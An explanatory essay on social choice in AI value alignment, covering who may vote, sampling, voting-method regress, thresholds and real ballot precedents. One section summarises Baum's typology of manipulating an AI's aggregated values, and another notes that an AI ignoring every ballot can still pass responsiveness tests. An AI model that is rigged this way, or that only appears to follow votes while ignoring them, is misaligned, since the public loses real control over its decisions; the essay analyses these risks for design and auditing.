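Even if the shortlist is fair, the city still has to decide who may vote on it. Suppose the city has 50,000 adults, and 2,000 of them have applied for home care. Of the applicants, 1,400 prefer Need and 600 prefer Admissions. Of the other 48,000 adults, 20,000 prefer Need and 28,000 prefer Admissions. If only applicants vote, Need wins by 1,400 to 600. If every adult votes, Admissions wins by 28,600 to 21,400. The city can't settle who may vote by holding another vote, because it would first have to decide whether the 48,000 may take part in that vote.

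Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's values must first decide whose preferences count (*standing*), how to find out what each person values (*measurement*), and how to combine the answers (*aggregation*). Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because an AI that asks society who belongs to society still needs a list of people to ask. Developers don't always say what they decided. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that work on value alignment often combines people's values only implicitly or indirectly.

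Seth Baum thinks this weakens the case for following society's values and strengthens the case for a moral view that the designers choose. But he points out that designers who choose a view by themselves give nobody else standing. His argument is therefore a better reason to stop calling votes neutral than to abandon them.

### Users, citizens and everyone affected

Users know a service well and live with its results, but they can also favor rules that burden other people. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster saves them time but harms the environment for everyone else. He cites a study in which a car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming. In home care, a vote limited to applicants would exclude the taxpayers who fund the care and everyone who may need it later.

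A vote for all adult citizens fits what democratic theorists call the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say to anyone who is subject to a decision. But electoral registers leave out children, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Parents can often speak for their children, but a 14-year-old girl who looks after her disabled mother has more at stake in the city's ballot than most adults.

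*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) contrasts this with the *all-affected principle*, which can give people a say across borders. If the next town shares the city's hospital, Admissions would free beds for that town and Need might not, so whether its people are affected depends on which rule wins. The city could give a vote to everyone any option might affect, but then the vote of a stranger who might one day want a hospital bed would count as much as Ana's.

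Future people can't vote. Baum warns that they will get little consideration unless designers give them standing from the start, because people usually care less about later generations than about their own. But the Earth may remain habitable for a few billion years. If every future person had one vote, they would outvote the living on everything, and the living would have to guess how future people would vote. The city could instead give a guardian of future residents a tenth of the votes, but that share doesn't follow from the principle of equal votes.

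Animals raise the same difficulty, since someone would have to infer their preferences from their behaviour. A rule about home care would hardly affect them, but a rule about spraying pesticides would. If only people vote on the pesticide rule, the interests of hedgehogs will count only as much as the voters care about them.

For home care, the most defensible electorate is probably all adult residents, with applicants holding a veto like the one Dong and colleagues propose for minorities. An electorate can also correct its own boundaries later. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them, but they had to wait until men were willing.

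### Changing the result by changing the voters

People who can't win a vote may try to change who votes or how votes are counted. Baum sorts these manipulations by the decision they exploit.

| | While designing the system | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give votes only to allies | Kill rivals, or keep them from voting |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to give up their values |
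| Aggregation | Draw voting districts to favour one side | None, because he counts any change to the aggregation as design |

In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, while another country spends its money on weapons and kills the first country's people. The AI then follows the killers' values. If only living people have standing, the count is correct, so the reason to condemn the attack must come from something other than the count. Baum also argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, today's population would probably put more value on nature and future generations. If AI systems ever get votes, anyone who can copy the software will be able to create voters.

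A city could shape its electorate without violence. Suppose only the 2,000 applicants can vote. Of these, 1,100 have disability scores above 50, and the other 900 score between 40 and 50. A proposal to raise the cut-off from 40 to 50 passes by 1,100 to 900. The 900 are no longer eligible for care, so they can't vote next year to lower the cut-off again. The remaining 1,100 could then vote to raise it to 60.

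Baum defines manipulation so broadly that it includes honest campaigning and teaching ethics, which he considers good ways to change people's values. Telling good manipulation from bad requires a standard that doesn't come from the vote. He suggests, as one option, an AI that mainly maximises total well-being and follows society's values only where doing so sacrifices little well-being. That would limit the damage from a rigged vote, but it would also put the designers' formula above every honest vote. He notes that AI systems which follow a vote are still mostly research projects, so few people have a reason to manipulate them yet. The city can take a simple precaution now by closing its register of voters before anyone knows what the question will be.

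### When a sample can replace the population

Asking 50,000 adults about every kind of case would be expensive. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out how many answers are enough. In the simplest version, every issue has two possible answers, such as Ana or Ben. Each observation is one random person's answer on one random issue, and important issues are drawn more often. A rule's score is the chance that it agrees with a random person on a random issue. The city adopts the permitted rule that agrees with the most sampled answers.

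With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every permitted rule's score in the sample will be within ε of its score in the whole population, as long as the number of observations is at least

(*c*/ε²) × *V* × (log *V* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here *c* is a constant, and *V* is the *VC dimension*, which measures how varied the permitted rules are. It is the largest number of issues on which those rules can produce every possible combination of answers.

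The winner's true score is then within 2ε of the best rule's. Suppose ε is five percentage points and the winner agrees with 70% of the sampled answers. Its true score is at least 65%. No other rule scored above 70% in the sample, so no other rule's true score is above 75%, and the winner is at most ten points worse than the best.

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so a country needs no more answers than a city. Halving the error takes more than four times as many answers. A more varied set of rules also takes more answers, because with enough rules, one will match the sample by luck. If the ballot has a fixed number of rules, a standard statistical inequality shows that, for an error of at most five points with 95% confidence, about 1,000 answers are enough to compare four rules and about 2,100 to compare a thousand. When issues have three or more possible answers,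 Qiu proves results similar to Arrow's theorem, so sampling doesn't avoid the conflicts between desirable conditions.

These guarantees depend on random selection. The 196 people who weighted the reasons for a lung transplant were volunteers, and recruiting more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't have made the sample representative. Even a random sample can include too few members of a small group to estimate their views accurately. Among 1,000 random adults in the city, only about 40 would be applicants, and the estimate of their support for Need could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points. The city should sample applicants separately if it wants to know what they think.

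A sample also can't consent for the people it leaves out, which matters if Gabriel is right about the value of active endorsement. If nobody asks Ana, she has endorsed nothing, even if the sample predicts her opinion perfectly. Giving her the same chance of selection as everyone else is fair, but it doesn't mean she agreed. Juries face the same objection, and their authority comes from the laws that set them up rather than from their statistical accuracy. The city could similarly hold a full vote on whether to use a sample, or let everyone accept or reject the rule the sample chooses.

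### A vote on the voting method

Once the city knows who votes, it has to choose how to count the votes. On the 21 ballots about home care, Equal wins by counting first places, Need wins by the Borda count, and Admissions wins by comparing options in pairs. The residents could vote on which method to use, but they would need a method to count that vote, and another to choose that method, and so on.

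Suppose each resident cares only about the result, so she ranks the three methods by which rule would win under each. A resident who ranks Equal first, Need second and Admissions third would prefer counting first places to the Borda count, and the Borda count to pairwise comparison.

| Method for counting this vote | Support for each method | Method chosen | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | First places 8, Borda 7, pairwise 6 | First places | Equal |
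| Borda count | Pairwise 24, Borda 23, first places 16 | Pairwise | Admissions |
| Pairwise comparison | Pairwise beats first places 13–8 and Borda 11–10 | Pairwise | Admissions |

The Borda count loses when it is used to choose the voting method. Need won the original count because it did so well against Waiting, but no method elects Waiting, so this advantage disappears in the vote on methods.

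Suppose the residents also vote on how to count the vote on methods. Counting first places would lead to Equal, and either of the other methods would lead to Admissions, which 13 of the 21 residents prefer to Equal. If those 13 all support the same one of the two, it wins under every method. The result is then always Admissions, and further votes on methods would not change it. If they split seven to six, however, counting first places would still win under its own count, with eight votes.

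A research report in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, calls this *regress convergence*. The researchers studied large societies that choose between counting first places, the Borda count and *anti-plurality*, which elects the option that the fewest voters rank last. With three options, the regress resolves about 98% of the time. This result is reassuring, but it depends on a short list of methods and on voters who care only about results, and some people would object to a dictatorship even if the dictator shared their tastes. The researchers also note that most of this theory takes as given who belongs to society, which is hard to justify when present and future generations disagree about who should bear a burden.

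### Methods that choose themselves

One way to try to justify a voting method is to check whether it wins a vote counted by that same method. *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) considers methods that treat all options alike and adopt any option that everyone ranks first. Among these, only dictatorships pass the test for every set of rankings and every finite list of rivals. A dictatorship passes because the dictator always gets her favourite option, so no other method can give her a better one.

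Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, show how the Borda count can fail to select itself when voters use it to choose a voting method. Two voters rank five options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and a third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. The Borda count elects *b*, with nine points against eight for *a*. Under a rival method, dictatorship, the first voter decides alone, and she picks *a*. Two of the three voters prefer *a* to *b*, so when they use the Borda count to choose between the two methods, they choose dictatorship.

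Passing the test on one set of ballots doesn't prove much either. In another of their examples, 19 voters rank four options, and four common methods each elect a different option, yet every method also chooses itself. Because there is one method for every option, voters rank the methods in the same order as the options they elect, so each method gives the same result as before. The same would happen in the city if a fourth method elected Waiting.

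Koray and Slinko think the original test is too strict because it compares a method with rivals that no society would consider. They suppose that a constitution already rules out any method that can elect one option when everyone prefers another. Some methods without a dictator then always choose themselves, but this helps only a society that has already agreed on such a constitution.

### Thresholds that survive their own use

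In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study how many votes a proposal should need to change the status quo, and they set a condition that is easier to meet. A threshold is *self-stable* if, when it also applies to votes on changing the threshold, no alternative has enough support to replace it.

Suppose a committee of ten decides on changes to the home care specification. Its members don't know what changes will be proposed, but they know their own voting habits. Six reformers each have a 99% chance of supporting any given change, and four cautious members each have a 1% chance.

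The reformers prefer a threshold of four votes. If exactly three people support a change, they are almost certainly three of the six reformers, so a given reformer has slightly less than a 50% chance of being one of them and would rather the change failed. If four people support it, her chance is nearly two thirds, so she wants it to pass. By similar reasoning, the cautious members prefer a threshold of eight.

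| Current threshold | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten prefer 4 and raise it |
| 4 | The four cautious members have enough votes to raise it |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers have enough votes to lower it to 4 |
| 7 or 8 | Neither group has enough votes to change it |
| 9 or 10 | All ten prefer 8 and lower it |

Only thresholds of seven and eight votes are self-stable. An ordinary majority of six isn't, because the reformers would lower it to four, and the cautious members could then raise it to eight. If all ten members had the same chance of supporting a change, they would all be happy with an ordinary majority, even if that chance were only 1%.

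Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In Barberà and Jackson's example with five voters, three prefer a threshold of two, one prefers three and one prefers four. Three votes are enough to lower a threshold of three to two, and two votes are enough to raise it back to three, so the threshold can alternate between two and three forever.

Requiring more votes to change the threshold than to make everyday decisions can stop this. Barberà and Jackson prove that an ordinary majority for everyday decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. Requiring two thirds isn't always enough. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 voters, just over two thirds, want to lower the everyday threshold below a majority.

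California had the opposite arrangement. Until 2000, school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4%, too little to pass a school bond even under the new requirement.

Barberà and Jackson's model covers only choices between a change and the status quo, so the city can't use it to choose among four rules. It also predicts which arrangements will last, not which are good. Bad arrangements can last too, especially if changing them requires unanimity.

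### Ending the regress in practice

A real city already has a voting method. Its charter or national law probably sets out how to hold a referendum, and residents can use that method until they change it. This avoids an endless series of votes on how to vote, but it also keeps any unfairness in the existing rules, including those on who is allowed to vote.

Requiring a supermajority for changes prevents the losers of each vote from immediately trying to replace the method, but it can also preserve a method that most voters have reason to replace. Suppose the charter sets first-place counting as the method and requires two thirds of voters to change it. On the home care ballots, 13 of the 21 residents would gain from pairwise comparison, because they prefer Admissions to Equal. They need 14 votes, so the city keeps counting first places.

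The city can also check whether every reasonable method elects the same rule. If so, nobody has much reason to argue about how to count. With the home care ballots, different reasonable methods elect different rules. An official who chose the method after seeing those ballots would in effect choose the rule, so the city should announce its method before the vote.

It could still publish the results under the other methods afterwards. If it had announced the Borda count, it would adopt Need and report that 11 of the 21 residents preferred Admissions. A result that close would be a good reason to hold the next vote within a year or two.

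## What became of formulas that the public voted on

There are few precedents for judging how long a rule chosen by ballot usually lasts. Three electorates have voted on formulas or risk scores for public decisions, and Facebook's users voted on the site's policies. Of these, only the Swiss formula is in force today.

| Vote | Rule | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2001 | A spending limit tied to revenue and the state of the economy | About 85% in favour | Still in force in 2026 |
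| Missouri, 2018 | A numerical test of fairness for electoral maps | 62% in favour | Voters replaced it in 2020, before its first use |
| California, 2020 | Risk assessments in place of cash bail | About 56% against | The law never took effect |
| Facebook, 2009–2012 | The site's policies | Turnout below the 30% threshold all three times | Facebook ended the votes |

### Switzerland's debt brake

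The Swiss "debt brake" limits what the federal government may spend each year:

spending limit = (expected revenue) × (trend output ÷ expected output).

Output is what the whole economy produces, and trend output is an estimate of what it would produce without booms and slumps. If the government expects 90 billion francs of revenue and output 1% below trend, it may spend about 90.9 billion, but only about 89.1 billion if it expects output 1% above trend. The government therefore borrows in slumps and saves in booms.

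Voters approved a constitutional article, not this formula. The article ties the limit to expected revenue, requires the government to take account of the economic situation, and leaves the details to ordinary law. The campaign was mainly about likely effects. Supporters wanted to stop debt from growing as it had in the 1990s, while Social Democrats and trade unions feared cuts to social spending.

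The formula still constrains the government. For 2027, ministers first expected to exceed the limit by about 1.3 billion francs and called for savings, according to Blick's *Im Parlament beginnt der Krieg um die Budget-Milliarden* (2026). The savings package cut spending by 1.4 billion, and taxes on company profits brought in more than expected. The formula allowed a deficit of 653 million, which implies a cyclical factor of about 1.007. The final proposal had an ordinary deficit of 486 million, 167 million below the limit.

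Parliament's lower house rejected that budget anyway on 3 December 2026, by 113 votes to 65 with seven abstentions, as Moneycab's *Nationalrat lehnt Voranschlag 2027 mit klarem Mehr ab* reports. According to cash.ch's *SVP, SP und Grüne bringen im Nationalrat das Budget 2027 zu Fall*, the right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed it because it wanted to spend less on foreign aid and asylum, while the Social Democrats and Greens wanted more for the climate and development aid and less for weapons. The upper house was due to debate the budget next, and the lower house planned to vote again on 14 December.

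The debt brake couldn't have prevented this quarrel, because it limits the total and leaves parliament to divide the money. That may be one reason it has lasted, since a party that dislikes a particular budget can fight over the division without attacking the formula. People who lose out under a rule that divides home care hours can't dispute the division without attacking the rule itself.

### Missouri's test for electoral maps

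Missouri redraws its state legislative districts after each census. In 2018, voters gave the job of drafting the maps to a nonpartisan demographer, who had to equalise the parties' *wasted votes*, meaning all votes for a losing candidate plus a winner's votes beyond the 50% needed to win. Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters each, and two parties with 250 votes each.

| | Red votes | Blue votes | Red wasted | Blue wasted |
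|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three districts | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Each of two districts | 35 | 65 | 35 | 15 |
| Whole state | 250 | 250 | 100 | 150 |

The difference is 50 wasted votes out of 500, or 10%, which is called the *efficiency gap*. Here it favours Red, which wins three of the five seats with half the votes. The demographer had to calculate the gap from the last three elections for president, governor and US senator, and bring it "as close to zero as practicable". It also had to stay near zero in simulated elections where the vote shifted by one to five percentage points towards either party.

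The ballot paper did not set out the formula. Its official wording, in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2018 Ballot Measures* (2018), mentions a change to the "process and criteria" for drawing districts, followed by five items on matters such as lobbyists' gifts, campaign donations and public records. A longer official explanation describes the demographer but not the formula. Opponents campaigned on who would win. King (2018) reports that they called the measure a Democratic attempt to rig the districts, and Lacy Clay, a Democratic congressman, argued that it would dilute the power of Black voters.

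Two years later, the Republican-led legislature put a replacement on the ballot. Call Newspapers' *Here's the full text of the two proposed Missouri constitutional amendments* (2020) shows that the measure abolished the demographer, returned map-drawing to commissions appointed by the governor, and moved partisan fairness to the bottom of the list of priorities. It kept the efficiency gap but allowed it to reach 15%. In an evenly split state with equal turnout everywhere, a 15% gap would let one party win 105 of the 163 seats in the Missouri House.

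The 15% wasn't on the ballot paper either. The first item was a ban on lobbyists' gifts, which were already limited to $5. The second was a lower limit on campaign contributions, which meant a cut from $2,500 to $2,400 for state senate candidates. The change to the process voters had approved in 2018 appeared only in the third item. The replacement passed with 51% of the vote.

Lieb (2020), in *Missouri voters reverse redistricting reforms before they could be used*, quotes a lawyer who doubted that voters fully understood they were repealing their own measure. The sponsor of the replacement saw no problem with letting them reconsider. Republicans argued that the original formula would have forced mapmakers to combine city Democrats and rural Republicans in long, thin districts. An Associated Press analysis had found that the formula would probably help Democrats reduce the Republicans' large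 majorities.

The politicians were plainly fighting over who would win. Voters' reasons are much harder to tell, because both ballots combined the maps with popular limits on money in politics and neither showed a number. It would have been a fairer test of support for the formula to ask voters separately whether the gap could be as large as 15%, with an example of the seats that would allow.

### California's risk scores

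In 2018, California's legislature passed a law to abolish cash bail, the money that people accused of crimes pay to go free until trial. Courts would instead use tools that sort people into low, medium and high risk of missing a court date or committing another crime. A typical tool adds up points for factors such as age, pending charges and earlier missed court dates. Bail companies collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law. Voters rejected it in November 2020 as Proposition 25.

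The law left the choice of tools to the courts, so voters again had no formula to judge, and nobody could look up how much a missed court date would count. Supporters of the law argued that cash bail frees rich people and jails poor people accused of the same crimes. Bail companies, which would have lost their business, paid for much of the campaign against the law. Some civil rights groups opposed it too, because the tools rely on criminal records that can reflect racial bias in policing.

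Many of those groups also disliked cash bail, but the ballot gave them no way to reject both systems, so the result doesn't show that Californians voted against algorithms. In 2021, the state's Supreme Court ruled that judges can't keep someone in jail only because they can't afford bail, which achieved part of the law's aim without risk scores.

### Facebook's 30% threshold

In February 2009, Facebook users protested against terms of service that seemed to give the company permanent rights over their posts. Facebook responded by promising to let users vote on later changes, and to treat the result as binding if at least 30% of active users took part.

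About 665,000 of Facebook's roughly 200 million users voted that April, and nearly three quarters chose the new terms the company had drafted. In June 2012, about 340,000 voted and 87% opposed the proposed changes, but turnout was too low to bind Facebook, which adopted them. That November, it proposed to end the votes altogether. About 670,000 people voted in December, and 88% objected. A binding result would have required around 300 million voters, so the company ended the votes.

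Users could read the competing documents, but few people study a website's terms. Facebook said the system had encouraged large numbers of comments rather than good ones, which may be true, since 7,000 comments were enough to trigger a vote. But Facebook gave up very little power, because it wrote the options, set a threshold that no vote came close to reaching, and could do as it liked when a vote fell short.

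### Testing whether an AI responds to votes

Facebook's users at least knew when the company had overruled them. Residents whose AI makes 2,000 decisions a month might not notice. Bachmann and colleagues propose tests for this that treat the AI as a voting method. They write its output as

*Y* = *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ),

where *X* is the input, such as this month's applicants, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are people's stated preferences.

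A system passes the *participation* test if including a person's preferences never gives that person a worse result than leaving them out. Facebook's threshold could fail this test. Suppose a site has 1,000 users and a vote is binding only if at least 300 of them take part. So far, 139 people have voted for the company's plan and 160 against. If one more supporter votes, turnout reaches 300 and the plan loses by 160 to 140. If she doesn't vote, the result isn't binding and the company can adopt the plan.

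An AI is too complicated for anyone to prove that leaving out a ballot never gives the voter a better result, so Bachmann and colleagues would count how often it does. With 100 sets of applicants and 200 ballots, the city could make 20,000 comparisons. If the voter did better without the ballot in 600 of them, the system would pass 97% of the time.

Three other tests check whether the system could have produced a result people prefer. It fails the *unanimity* test if everyone prefers another possible result, and the *majority* test if more than half do. It fails the *Pareto* test if another result is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Testers can't check every possible division of the hours, so they would either sample some alternatives or compare the result with what the system produces when it ignores all the votes, to see whether voting led to a result that everyone likes less.

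No system can always pass the majority test, because when preferences form a cycle, as Nora, Paul and Iris's did, a majority will prefer some other result to whichever one is chosen. Many AI systems' answers also vary by chance. If repeating a run leaves a resident worse off 5% of the time, a participation test would show a failure rate of about 5% even if her ballot had no effect. The city should therefore first measure how much the results vary with identical ballots. And since residents can't judge 20,000 pairs of results, another model would probably have to predict their preferences, and its mistakes would affect the score.

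A more serious gap is that these tests can reveal votes that backfire, but not votes that do nothing. A system that ignores every ballot passes the participation test if its answers don't vary, because leaving someone out changes nothing. It also passes the comparison with the version that ignores the votes, because the two are identical. The city should therefore also change the winning rule in a trial run and check that the decisions change as they should. Ana should get the ten hours under Need and lose them to Ben under Admissions.

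The most direct way to check a fixed formula that voters have chosen is to repeat the calculation. Missouri's demographer would have had to file the data behind each map, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Overview*, so either party could have recalculated the gap. The city can't publish medical files, but it could let independent auditors rerun a random sample of decisions and report how many match.

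### When people adapt to the formula

Even if a system applies a formula faithfully, its results can move away from what voters wanted, because people change their behaviour once they know what the formula measures. Economists call this *Goodhart's law*: a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Suppose the residents adopt Admissions, and the AI predicts hospital stays partly from the falls that applicants report. In the first year, 100 people report at least two falls, and 40 of them would go into hospital without extra care. Families then learn that reporting falls brings more hours of care. The next year, another 100 people report stumbles they would once have ignored, and only five of them would go into hospital. The risk across all 200 people is now 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, down from 40%.

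If the city keeps the old prediction of 40%, it sends hours to people who need them less. If it retrains the AI, the prediction falls to 22.5% for everyone with two reported falls, including Ben, who reported honestly, and families then have a reason to report three falls.

People can also exempt things from the formula. Germany's parliament adopted its own debt brake without a referendum. *Größter Haushalt seit Corona lässt den Schuldenberg wachsen* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved about €123 billion of new borrowing for 2027. Of this, €84.55 billion was for defence and security spending that the rule exempts, and the borrowing that did count was exactly at the limit.

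So a rule can't stay frozen, but frequent changes also cause problems. Optimism complained that changing its algorithms reduced trust, and families need to know whether their carer will still come next month. The city could retrain its prediction model once a year, on a fixed date, without changing the objective. Before each update, it would publish how many hours would move from one group to another, and it would hold a new vote if the total exceeded, say, 5%.

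### Review dates, thresholds and emergencies

Missouri's voters replaced their formula before anyone had used it to draw a map, so they never learned whether it would have produced fair districts or long, thin ones. To guarantee a trial, a rule for home care could bar repeal for the first year and require a review at the end. The rule should stay in force after that review unless voters replace it. If it lapsed automatically, its opponents could end it just by delaying the next vote.

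A high threshold for changing a measure protects it for longer. In November 2026, Missouri voters approved Amendment 6 by 60% to 40% (KCUR, *Missouri voters gave 2 big wins to direct democracy*, 2026). Lawmakers now need 80% of each chamber to put a change to a popular vote if the original measure was proposed and passed by citizens. In 2020, Republicans held more than two thirds of the seats but less than 80%, so under this rule they would have needed Democratic votes to put their replacement on the ballot. The amendment also gives ordinary laws much stronger protection. In 2025, lawmakers overturned a paid sick leave policy that almost 58% of voters had approved the year before (KBIA, *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4*, 2026).

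Raising the threshold for voters themselves is harder to defend. In August 2026, Missourians rejected a proposal to require citizens' constitutional amendments to win in all eight congressional districts. An early count showed about 82% against. According to KIRO 7's *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments*, recent amendments on abortion, marijuana, sports betting and Medicaid each passed with 53% or less. All would have failed under the proposed rule, which would have protected existing rules mostly by preventing new ones.

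High thresholds also make mistakes hard to correct. The lung score's blood type error needed a quick correction, and winning 80% of two chambers and then a referendum would have taken far too long. Switzerland keeps its principle in the constitution, which only a majority of both voters and cantons can change, and its formula in ordinary law. The city could likewise make the objective hard to change and the technical settings easy to change. But Missouri's 15% would also have looked like a technical setting, and Lieb quotes the view that it diluted the formula "almost to the point of irrelevance". The city should therefore base the threshold for each change on how many hours the change would move, regardless of where it appears in the specification.

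Emergencies need an even faster procedure, so the Swiss parliament can exceed the debt brake's normal limit in exceptional circumstances if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees. The government records this spending separately, and later budgets have to make up for it. Four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the 2026 budget still counted 470 million francs for people from Ukraine as extraordinary, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *2026 budget wrapped up* (2026). After the pandemic, parliament gave itself until 2035 to pay off the extraordinary debt. But the government opposed a parliamentary committee's proposal for a 15-billion-franc fund for the army and Ukraine outside the debt brake, Swissinfo reports.

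For home care, a flood clause could let officials suspend the rule for 30 days, and the council would have to vote on any extension. Officials would publish how many hours they had moved and from whom, then return those hours over the following months. The German exemption has no comparable repayment requirement, so nothing in it brings borrowing back under the limit.
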